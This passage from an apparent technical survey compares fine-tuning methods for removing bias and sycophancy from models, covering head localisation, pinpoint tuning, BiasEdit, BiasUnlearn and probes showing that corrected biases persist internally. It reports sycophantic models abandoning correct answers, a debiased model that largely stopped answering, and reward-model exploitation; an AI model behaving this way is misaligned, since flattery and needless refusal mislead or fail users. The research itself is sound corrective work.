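SWiFT improved both measures, but an AUC of 0.668 is still poor for a diagnostic tool. SWiFT's lead over full fine-tuning may not come entirely from the mask, because the method also resets part of the last layer. Unlike AIM-Fair, SWiFT requires a skin-tone label for every image in the correction set.

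A penalty on change needs no ranking of weights at all. Penzel, Stein and Denzler, in *Reducing Bias in Pre-Trained Models by Tuning While Penalizing Change*, freeze the original weights θ and train an added set of changes Δ, which starts at zero:

loss = ordinary loss of the model with weights θ + Δ, plus λ × size of Δ

This resembles LoRA, except that Δ has as many entries as the model has parameters, and the penalty keeps it small. Half of the penalty is the sum of absolute changes, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, so training determines which weights change. Training stops as soon as the model classifies all the correction images correctly.

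Penzel and colleagues designed the method for 1 to 32 counter-examples. One of their tests used the coloured patches in skin photographs that Le and colleagues also studied. Pasting patches onto images of melanoma lowered the biased networks' average accuracy from 86.5% to 80.1%, and the corrections used such patched images. The penalty worked especially well with very few images. With more images, ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate also helped if it used the same stopping rule. Without that rule, it tended to overfit.

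### Locating a bias in a language model

Retraining each part in turn takes a lot of compute when a transformer has dozens of layers and hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so researchers first look for the parts that produce the bias.

The *logit lens* applies the output layer to an intermediate layer's activations, which gives the prediction the model would make if its computation stopped there. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, 2025) used it on prompts whose context favoured a stereotype, and measured at each layer how far the predictions for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers diverged. The divergence peaked at layers 15 to 20 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at layers 12 to 15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the layers where the difference is clearest when decoded with the output layer, but earlier layers may already have computed it in another form.

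A more direct technique is to change one component and see how the output changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, used *path patching* to find the attention heads behind one kind of sycophancy, in which a model abandons its answer when the user doubts it. They ran the model on a challenge ("I don't think that is true, are you sure?") and on a nearly identical prompt in which the user agrees. They then reran the challenge, replacing one head's output with its output from the prompt in which the user agrees. If this made "Apologies" less likely as the model's first word, relative to "Yes", that head had contributed to the model backing down.

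Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. In Llama-2-13B, the strongest one changed the measure by 5.1%. Chen and colleagues then switched off the strongest heads one after another by replacing their outputs with an average. This reduced the model's apologies from 100% to 18% of challenges and raised its accuracy after a challenge from 30% to about 40%. These heads therefore help cause the behaviour, although switching them off reduced apologies far more than it improved accuracy.

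### Training only the located heads

*Pinpoint tuning*, the method that Chen and colleagues built on this search, fine-tunes the located heads and freezes everything else. The training conversations teach the model to defend correct answers and to correct wrong ones. For Llama-2-13B they trained 64 heads, with 168 million parameters out of 13 billion:

| Training | Doesn't apologise | Keeps a correct answer | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
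|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 located heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | — |
| LoRA | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| LoRA on the located heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 36.9% |

Pinpoint tuning corrected the behaviour slightly better than full fine-tuning, without the loss in arithmetic. But tuning 64 random heads achieved more than 80% of pinpoint tuning's improvement on both measures of sycophancy, so most of the effect came from the training data. Choosing the right heads added the rest and made the result more stable. Ordinary LoRA also preserved arithmetic, so a developer can get that benefit without locating specific heads.

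The correction hardly extended to other forms of sycophancy. On opinion questions about language research, philosophy and politics, the share of answers that matched the user's view fell only from 83.5% to 81.3% on average. Full fine-tuning lowered it to 80.7%, which is not meaningfully better.

Two reruns from 2026 suggest the same weakness. Mytsyk and colleagues used LoRA to train 32 heads of SmolLM3-3B on their true-or-false questions. Under the system prompt used in training, the share of answers that changed with the user's statement fell from 24% to 3%. Under their second prompt, which also asks for a prediction, it fell only from about 27% to 19%, and accuracy dropped by 12 points with the user's statement and 15 points without it. Fine-tuning on counter-examples without restricting the heads had worked under both prompts, so the narrow selection probably caused the poor results under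 the second.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 48 heads in each of two Gemma-2 models on data from Chen and colleagues' pipeline, then tested the models on opinion questions. Sycophancy changed by less than 1.5 points on every survey in both models. The training data contained challenges to factual answers but no stated opinions, so this result is weak evidence about how pinpoint tuning performs on the task it was designed for. It does suggest that the heads that respond to "are you sure?" do not control sycophancy in general, or at least that this training does not make them do so.

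### Training selected neurons

O'Brien and colleagues' own method works at a finer scale and targets the MLPs, which Chen and colleagues leave frozen. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A probe trained on these features distinguishes sycophantic from honest answers. The method then converts the probe's weights back into scores for individual neurons, selects roughly the top 3% across several layers, and zeroes the gradients of all other weights during fine-tuning. An extra loss term keeps the model's output close to the original model's.

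| Share of answers matching the user | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-research survey | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy survey | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Political quiz | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

The first two rows show large reductions. O'Brien and colleagues also list the political quiz as an improvement, but by their own figures both models became much more sycophantic on it. The values near 50% are ambiguous because random answers would also produce them. When they skipped the autoencoder and trained the probe on raw activations, the results were similar, though slightly worse on most surveys and better on the 9B model's language-research questions. The sparse features may make the selection easier to interpret, but these tests are little evidence that the features make it more effective.

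### How BiasEdit changes chosen layers

BiasEdit, the stereotype-editing method that Chand and colleagues tested, also leaves most of the model unchanged. It trains small auxiliary networks, called editors, to output changes to the chosen layers' weights, rather than fine-tuning those layers in the usual way. One part of the loss is low when the edited model assigns equal probability to the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence. The other part, the retention loss, is low when the model's predictions for unrelated text stay the same. The developer then adds the editors' output to the original weights.

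BiasEdit makes local changes to a model, but the developer still has to decide which layers to edit. Its retention loss protects only behaviour that resembles the text used to compute it.

### When the location doesn't predict the best place to train

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) give good reason not to retrain a part of the model just because a probe detects the bias most clearly there. They trained probes to recognise, from the activations of Gemma-3-4B, when the model was about to abandon a correct answer. Probes on the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, were up to 99.6% accurate, and probes on the MLPs up to 97.3%. Among the attention heads, only a few in the middle layers carried a strong signal.

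They then pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with honest answers and measured accuracy after the user's challenge:

| Where the push was applied | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| MLP | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| MLP, random direction | 45.1% | 42.0% |

In the MLPs, pushing activations in a random direction worked better than pushing them in a direction based on a probe with 97% accuracy. A probe can detect a behaviour accurately in a layer that is a poor place to change it, for example because later layers don't use the information the probe detects or because the same activations serve many other purposes.

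Xia's experiment had a similar outcome. Layer 16 of the Llama model was among the layers where the stereotype became most visible, but shifting the activations there made 97% of the answers unusable at every strength tested. Adjusting the final word scores instead reduced stereotyped choices from 61.5% to 23.4% at one setting, with fewer than 1% of the answers invalid.

Both experiments changed activations while the model was running and trained no weights. Fine-tuning can find subtler changes than adding one fixed direction, so a layer where adding a direction works badly might still be trainable. But random heads also worked in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to be cautious about using a bias's location to decide what to train. Locating a bias can suggest candidates, but choosing between them requires comparing them on held-out data.

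### A procedure for choosing

1. For a classifier with balanced real examples, retrain the last layer first. If the worst group does well enough on new data, there is no need to go deeper.
2. Otherwise, fine-tune one block at a time on the same examples, and also run full fine-tuning with early stopping. Choose by worst-group accuracy on held-out data.
3. If the counter-examples are synthetic, include LoRA and runs that freeze one block, and judge all of them on real examples. AIM-Fair's selection is worth trying if these runs lose too much accuracy and the real bias is known well enough to imitate.
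4. With only a handful of counter-examples, penalise changes to the weights and stop once the model gets the examples right.
5. For a language model, begin with LoRA on all layers, which requires no search. If the bias persists or other abilities suffer, locate the responsible heads by patching and restrict LoRA to them. Train the same number of random heads as a control.
6. Prefer the narrower selection only if it also wins under a system prompt that the training didn't use.

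## Checking for damage to other behaviour

Training only a few layers or heads limits how much of a model changes, but those parts may also affect behaviour unrelated to the bias. A developer therefore has to run the same tests on the original and corrected models to check behaviour that the correction was not meant to change.

| What to measure | A suitable test | How damage shows |
|---|---|---|
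| General ability | Exams in reasoning and knowledge | Accuracy falls |
| Fluency | LMS, or predictions on ordinary text | The model confuses sense with nonsense |
| Willingness to answer | Open questions about social groups | Refusals and vague answers increase |
| Other biases | A separate score for each domain | One domain gets worse while the average improves |
| Reversed bias | A score that keeps its direction | SS falls below 50, or the model rejects users who are right |

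### Ability, fluency and refusals

Correcting a bias often leaves general ability largely intact. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found tiny changes in understanding, reasoning and truthfulness after ordinary fine-tuning and after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Editing the weights with a "task vector", a fixed set of changes computed from another training run, reduced bias more but also lowered general ability.

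A loss of fluency can look like a successful correction, because a model that ranks sentences at random has an SS of 50. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, applied Self-Debias, which adjusts a model's output during generation, to Mistral-7B. SS improved from 65.2 to 54.5, but LMS fell by 33 points. Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on anti-stereotypes instead raised LMS by 4.3 points, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark's style.

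A model's harm score can also fall because the model refuses to answer. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, trained models to work through stereotypes step by step and, in some set-ups, also had them revise their own answers. In an open-ended test of Llama-3.1-8B, training plus revision cut the harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 6. But the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, so the model had nearly stopped answering. Training alone left refusals unchanged and reduced the harm score only to 0.76.

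### Side effects in 160 experiments

Chand and colleagues tested whether correcting one stereotype affects others. They applied four techniques to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

- *Logit steering* finds the direction in the activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it at the penultimate layer while the model runs.
- *Activation patching*, as they use the term, does the same at the last five layers.
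- *Prompt debiasing* adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype, with examples.
- *BiasEdit* changes the weights of the penultimate layer.

Each technique targeted gender, profession, race and religion separately in each model, for a total of 160 experiments. Scoring every experiment on all four domains gave 640 evaluations, 160 on the targeted domain and 480 on the other three.

ICAT improved significantly on the targeted domain in 20.6% of cases (33 of 160) and worsened significantly in 31.5% of the evaluations on other domains (about 151 of 480). If the techniques had no effect, about 12 declines would still appear significant at the usual 5% level, so chance can't explain most of the side effects. Because the first percentage counts only improvements and the second only declines, together they don't show the net effect.

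ICAT can also fall because LMS falls, without any increase in bias. On average, targeting race lowered ICAT by 1.7 points on race and by 3.2 points on profession. Targeting profession lowered it by 3.2 points on profession. LMS fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. Some of the apparent spillover is therefore probably a general loss of fluency, which would lower ICAT in every domain.

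BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score (SS) in 72.5% of its runs, prompting in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. A technique that did nothing would lower SS in about half its runs, so by this measure only BiasEdit clearly worked. Its results also varied by far the most, and in one of the runs where it most reduced an untargeted bias, LMS fell by more than 20%. Chand and colleagues counted any fall in SS as a success, even one that took the score below 50.

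They may have underrated BiasEdit, which they adapted from single sentences to pairs of sentences. For consistency, they also edited the penultimate layer of every model, although BiasEdit's developers had found that the best layers have to be located by experiment.

Religion showed both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn religion together with race and gender because the training text discusses them together. They also mention that the small number of test items on religion may explain the result.

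The study did not test fine-tuning on counter-examples. Three of its techniques don't change the weights, and BiasEdit doesn't fine-tune them in the usual way. The study is still a good reason to check for side effects after fine-tuning, but its percentages don't estimate how often fine-tuning causes them.

### Fine-tuning on gender alone

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) come closer to that question in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They used DPO to train three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. One question describes a male and a female teacher and asks who is bad at the job. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other version gives enough information to decide.

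Overall accuracy rose on every other attribute in all three models. But on ambiguous questions, accuracy fell significantly for physical appearance in all three, and Llama 3.1 8B also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. Large gains on unambiguous questions outweighed these losses in the overall scores. Since half the training questions had a definite answer, the models may have become more likely to name someone. That can't be the whole explanation, because average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose slightly. Some of Mistral 7B's gains had nothing to do with bias, because it had often failed to answer in the required format before training.

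Raj and colleagues, who also trained on gender alone, report a more encouraging result, with bias on other dimensions falling by up to 14.8% relative to the original model. Their training examples pair a biased statement, such as a company's refusal to promote non-binary employees, with a response that applies one of five procedures from social psychology. One procedure is to identify the stereotype, imagine a person who contradicts it, and describe that person in detail. Each LoRA run used 500 such examples and 100 ordinary instructions.

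The 14.8% is the best result and, according to the paper's abstract, came from the set-ups with revision, in which the model is prompted to apply the same procedure to its first answer. Raj and colleagues' main experiment, which trained on all nine dimensions, shows how much revision matters. The table gives the reduction in bias for Llama-3.1-8B, in points. CrowS-Pairs compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, while WinoBias and WinoGender test how a model interprets pronouns.

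| Benchmark | Training alone | Revision alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.7 | 11.8 | 15.0 |
| StereoSet | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | −0.3 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| BBQ, clear | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| WinoBias | 1.5 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| WinoGender | −3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Across the three models they tested, training alone produced 18 such estimates. Only two were clear improvements, and one was a clear deterioration.

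### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is the kind of intervention. An instruction to look for stereotypes and revise the answer applies to age or religion as readily as to gender, whatever the training data covered. The training responses also teach a general procedure, not only facts about one group. Removing a direction from the activations is much less selective, because it affects everything else the model represents along that direction.

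The measurements differ too. Chand and colleagues' main score falls when a model becomes less fluent, whereas Raj and colleagues measure bias and reasoning separately. Counting significant declines also makes the damage look worse than reporting the best of many results does. Raj and colleagues used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, which may be damaged less by a correction. None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

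There is some evidence that biases partly overlap inside a model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) located a direction in the activations for each of several biases. Shifting the activations along one bias's direction partly corrected others, but each bias's own direction corrected it best. Overlap can also help a correction spread. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned small BERT-era models to make the same predictions for different genders and races. Scores also improved for nationality, religion, physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

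A sensible experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of one model, one on counter-examples about gender and the other on the same number about several groups, and score both on every domain. Until someone does this, a developer should expect that correcting one bias could make others better or worse. The same applies to reward models, where removing one bias can leave a language model exploiting another.

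### When the correction reverses the bias

Anti-stereotypes, like the padded answers used to correct a reward model, keep pushing the model in the same direction after the bias is gone. Liu and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on anti-stereotypes from StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is again ideal, the gender score went from 60.3 to 40.1, so the model was about as biased as before in the opposite direction. ICAT would miss such a reversal because it treats 40 and 60 alike. Raj and colleagues' normalised score would miss it too, because it is the distance from the ideal value. Their unnormalised results show that a competing method, DebiasNLG, took Llama-3.1-8B from 65.2 to 9.4 on CrowS-Pairs.

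Averaging over domains can also hide a reversal. After the same kind of fine-tuning, GPT2-Large had an overall SS of 52.6 on StereoSet, close to the ideal of 50. But it scored 67.1 on gender, slightly worse than before fine-tuning, and 47.2 on race, where the bias had reversed. The domains reach 50 at different points in training, so no single stopping point suits them all.

Deployed models may show something similar. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for demographic biases that models don't mention in their explanations. Across six models and three tasks, all 22 gender biases it found favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Overcorrection during safety training is one possible cause, but the paper has no direct evidence for it. Comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version would test this better.

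### BiasUnlearn's safeguards

*BiasUnlearn*, Liu and colleagues' own method, trains a LoRA addition with three losses:

total loss = 0.4 × forgetting + 0.4 × retention + 0.2 × drift

The *forgetting* loss lowers the probability of stereotyped text:

forgetting = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

Here p is the text's current probability, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The gradient of the loss with respect to log p is 2σ(β log(p/p₀)). With β = 1, this is 1 at the start and 0.18 once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. Maximising the ordinary loss on stereotypes can wreck the model because the corresponding gradient does not shrink as the probability falls.

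The *retention* loss is ordinary training on anti-stereotypes. The *drift* loss penalises changes in the model's predictions for unrelated text.

Forgetting stereotypes and learning anti-stereotypes both lower SS, so Liu and colleagues added two safeguards against reversing the bias. They included some anti-stereotypes among the texts to be forgotten, which weakens this effect. They also check SS for each domain during training, and when it drops below 50, they swap that domain's two datasets so that training raises SS again.

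Each of these checks uses only 50 examples, which gives SS a standard error of about 7 points. A domain whose true score is 55 would score below 50 in about one check in five, and the swap would then strengthen a remaining stereotype. Later checks can undo the mistake, but a larger validation set would make it rarer.

On StereoSet, BiasUnlearn moved the overall SS of Llama3-8B from 67.7 to 51.7 and that of Mistral-7B from 65.2 to 49.9. LMS fell by 0.4 and 1.4 points. BiasEdit overshot to about 45 or 46 on both models, and its losses in LMS were 26 and 14 points. These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for Llama3-8B:

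| Training | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 59.1 | 74.3 |
| Anti-stereotypes only | 40.1 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| BiasEdit | 46.0 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.6 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

BiasUnlearn did not train on CrowS-Pairs, so its result there is better evidence than its StereoSet scores. However, Liu and colleagues evaluated different checkpoints on the two benchmarks, so the results don't show that one set of weights does well on both. The general ability of the chat versions of these models changed little. On MT-bench, a test of conversation graded out of 10, Llama3-8B's score fell from 7.83 to 7.68.

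They also removed parts of the method in turn on GPT2-Large and compared the models after 1,000 steps:

| Version | SS | LMS |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.7 | 93.0 |
| No retention loss | 47.6 | 57.7 |
| No drift loss | 43.1 | 88.2 |
| No anti-stereotypes among the texts to forget | 44.7 | 86.8 |

The drift loss did at least as much to prevent reversal as the safeguard designed for that purpose. This comparison doesn't include a version without swapping, so swapping's contribution is unknown.

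A simpler precaution is to fine-tune on equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. When Liu and colleagues did this, SS rarely dropped below 50, but the correction was weaker. DPO could bring SS to 50, but SS kept falling as training went on, so training had to stop at the right moment.

### Stubbornness after a sycophancy correction

The opposite fault to sycophancy is failing to change an answer when there is good reason to. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared many models and found that those that seldom adopt a user's position also seldom adopt the same position when it comes from a source described as reliable. The correlation was 0.90 among open-weight models. A low sycophancy score may therefore partly reflect a general resistance to changing answers.

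*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found the same trade-off in several interventions, which made models resist unsupported objections but also ignore real evidence, sometimes even when the training also aimed to make them respond to evidence. Resisting objections and responding to evidence rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads, which makes it hard to change one alone.

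A direct check is to have the user suggest the right answer to questions the model gets wrong. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) did this with 1,000 questions per model. After correction, Mistral accepted the user's answer 64.8% of the time and Qwen 79.6%. To interpret these rates, we also need to know how often each model accepted right answers before correction and how it responds to wrong ones. The check matters most for training sets like Mytsyk and colleagues', in which the user is always wrong.

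## Checking whether the bias is still represented inside the model

A model can pass every test of its answers while its activations still contain all the information the bias depends on. Retraining only the last layer always leaves that information in place, because it doesn't change the earlier layers that compute those activations.

Let φ(x) be the features that the frozen layers compute from an input x, and let s be the spurious feature, such as the forest behind a bird. A probe is a function g that guesses s from φ(x), so

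accuracy of the probe = share of inputs for which g(φ(x)) = s

Retraining changes only the last layer's weights, which don't appear in this expression, so every probe, simple or complicated, scores exactly as it did before.

The bias can also come back if someone refits the last layer on the original, unbalanced data. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, which depends only on the features, the labels and the strength of the penalty. All three are the same as before the correction, so refitting produces the same layer as it would have without the correction.

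Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, found that full fine-tuning can leave the same weakness. They trained RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they computed how much more often the model correctly classified women than men, and correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation was 0.76 with the original data and 0.32 when they discarded examples until every occupation had as many women as men. When they refitted only the last layer of the model trained on the balanced data, using the original data, the correlation rose to 0.70. Although training could change every layer, most of the correction was in the last one. Another measure, the gap between what a predicted occupation implies for women and for men, rose only from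 1.22 to 1.32, compared with 9.70 for the uncorrected model after the same refit.

### Debiased word embeddings

The worry is older than today's language models. A *word embedding* gives each word one fixed list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its projection on the direction g from "she" to "he", scaled to length 1, and subtracted that projection from every word that should be neutral:

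w′ = w − (w · g)g

The new projection w′ · g is exactly zero, so by this measure the bias is gone. But the similarity between two neutral words hardly changes:

w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6 and each has a projection of −0.2, removing those projections lowers their similarity to 0.56. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and other words with the same stereotype.

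Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information survived debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, according to the original embeddings, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort them into two groups without labels. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either test. They also tested embeddings that other researchers had trained from scratch to confine gender, as far as possible, to one number that users could drop.

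| Correction | Clusters match gender: uncorrected → corrected | Classifier accuracy: uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gender direction removed | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.3% → 88.9% |
| Gender confined to one number | 100% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Some of this may reflect topic rather than stereotype. The most biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" for women and "rookie" and "training camp" for men, and an algorithm could separate many such words by telling sport from clothing. The results for occupations are harder to explain this way. Before the correction, an occupation's bias had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of male-biased words among its neighbours. After the correction removed the gender direction, the correlation was still 0.61.

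After this criticism, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the method to whole sentences in BERT. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, they described the resulting vectors as free of bias, which is true only if the bias is nothing more than the projection they subtracted. On a test that pairs men's and women's names with words for career and family, the effect size went from 0.477 to −0.096. In a BERT already fine-tuned for sentiment analysis, it moved further from zero, from 0.036 to −0.109.

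### Stronger correction and more accessible bias

Correcting a bias can make the cue behind it easier to find inside the model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found this in BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to answer "yes" when the first sentence contains all the words of the second, which is wrong for pairs like "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer".

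The corrections used no synthetic data. A weak model first learns the shortcut, and the main model then pays less attention to examples that the weak model gets right. In the variant that worked best, the loss on each example is

loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ × log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and the main model give to the right label. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut solves with 90% probability has a weight of 0.01, and one where it gives the right label only 20% has a weight of 0.64.

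Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear probe to detect the overlap of words from the model's activations. Accuracy alone is a coarse measure, because one probe may reach 92% after a hundred examples and another only after ten thousand. They therefore used *minimum description length*, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to somebody who has the activations. The probe trains on a small part of the data and predicts the next part, where each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it. It then trains on both parts and predicts a third, and so on. The result is

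compression = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with it

Encoding a thousand yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe reduces the total to 250 bits, the compression is 4. High compression means that a probe can extract the information with few examples and few mistakes.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Correct when overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | — |
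| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | — |
| Fine-tuned, uncorrected | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Corrected, weak model given the cue | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Corrected, weak model finds the cue itself | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the models that resisted the shortcut best were generally those from which the probe could read it most easily. Their best evidence is that strengthening the correction in one method, by raising γ from 1 to 4, also raised compression, the measure of how easily the probe reads the shortcut. The rest of their evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, but each of these correlations rests on only six to eight models, and none quite reaches significance at the usual 5% level. On another dataset, two corrected models had lower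 compression than the uncorrected one and still did better on misleading pairs.

Mendelson and Belinkov's tentative explanation is that finer information about the cue may help a model generalise. To detect when overlap is misleading, a model must represent the overlap in more detail than it would need to follow the shortcut. If so, higher compression can be a sign of a good correction.

Orgad and colleagues used the same measure for gender and got mixed results. Removing names and gendered words from the biographies reduced compression from 4.12 to 1.70, but repeating examples to balance the data raised it to 8.52. They tested counterfactual data augmentation on a different task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, where it reduced compression from 1.98 to 1.50. Augmentation also reduced the gap in F1 score between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3.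 When they then refitted the last layer on biased data, the gap rose only to 3.7, so more than half of the correction was in the layers below.

They suggest that social biases may behave differently from shortcuts in datasets, but the kind of correction could matter just as much. Deleting or swapping gendered words makes gender less useful throughout training, while giving some examples more weight leaves the cue in the text and rewards the model for representing it. The results for the biographies partly fit this explanation, since removing the words lowered compression and repeating examples raised it. But discarding examples, which also leaves the cue in the text, changed compression little, from 4.12 to 3.57.

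### Controls for a probe

A probe's score means little without several comparisons. In Orgad and colleagues' tests on biographies, gender had a compression of 5.61 in a RoBERTa with random weights, more than in the trained, uncorrected model. The biographies contain words such as "she", and even an untrained network preserves some trace of them.

- Run the same probe on an untrained network, on the pretrained model and on the uncorrected fine-tuned model. Only the last of these comparisons measures the effect of the correction.
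- Test the probe on words or datasets that it has not trained on. Otherwise it can memorise that "nurse" counts as female without finding any general representation of gender.
- Remove the cue from the input and probe again. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* used activations from pretrained models to predict on which questions their post-trained versions would give in to a misleading cue. When the cue was the user's own suggestion, the score was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.54 for the same questions without the suggestion, so little of the 0.70 came from some questions simply being harder. For five other cues the two scores were almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.52 on average, which leaves hardly any evidence that the pretrained models represented those cues.
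- Train a new probe on the corrected model as well as reusing the old one. The old probe can fail because the correction moved the information to another direction.
- Read more than one layer and more than one token. In the models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a probe at one token would have suggested that fine-tuning had eroded a concept which was intact at an earlier token.

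### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Probes can find representations that have survived a correction, but they don't explain how the behaviour changed while those representations stayed. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, using small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They trained one model to count letters in artificial strings, and the letter to count was "a" in almost all of the counting examples. They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the simplest solution was to keep counting "a" and add one.

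After fine-tuning, the model appeared to have lost the ability to count "a"s. Jain and colleagues deleted the neurons whose removal most improved its performance on that task. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability and made the model worse at counting "b"s. They call the deleted part a *wrapper*, a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an ability without changing the ability itself. Linear probes could still recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers.

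The result held when the learning rate in fine-tuning was a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining and the old ability was a shortcut that happened to fit the new data. With a learning rate ten times higher and no such shortcut in the data, fine-tuning could change the computation itself.

Jain and colleagues also trained small models to write children's stories and then to leave out plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories had a twist. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists raised the share to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/16, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. The difference would then be nine stories against five. The training loss, which doesn't depend on such a small sample, also supports a difference,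 since the control model's loss never fell as low as that of the other models.

### Evidence from larger models

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that fine-tuning usually changes a model's behavior long before it changes the model's representations. This is weaker than claiming that deleting a dozen neurons can undo a bias correction, which nobody has done in a large chat model. Letter counting is also very different from sycophancy, so results on one may not apply to the other.

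*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between a change in a model's output and a change in its internal representations. Transformers learned an artificial grammar with six ways of expanding each symbol, then trained on text that used only three of the six. The models soon almost stopped producing the other three, but for a long time they could still read them in a text and predict what came next. Their internal representations began to change only after orders of magnitude more steps. A transformer trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

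The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate η. A steady push moves a weight by about η at every step, so the number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η. Random noise partly cancels itself and moves the weight by only about η√t in t steps, so the number needed is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues found the first pattern for behaviour and the second for representations, so halving the learning rate doubles the steps needed to suppress a behaviour and quadruples the steps needed for the representation to fade.

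A low learning rate, a short training run and a penalty for moving away from the original weights all protect the model's other abilities. Luo and colleagues found that such a penalty delays or prevents the fading of old representations, so these precautions probably help to preserve the representation of the bias too.

*Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) found that fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters could still process activations from their original versions, which often made them revert to their original behaviour. Whether the old representation survives seems to depend on the concept. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) reports that post-training barely changes the direction for truthfulness but does change the direction for refusing a request.

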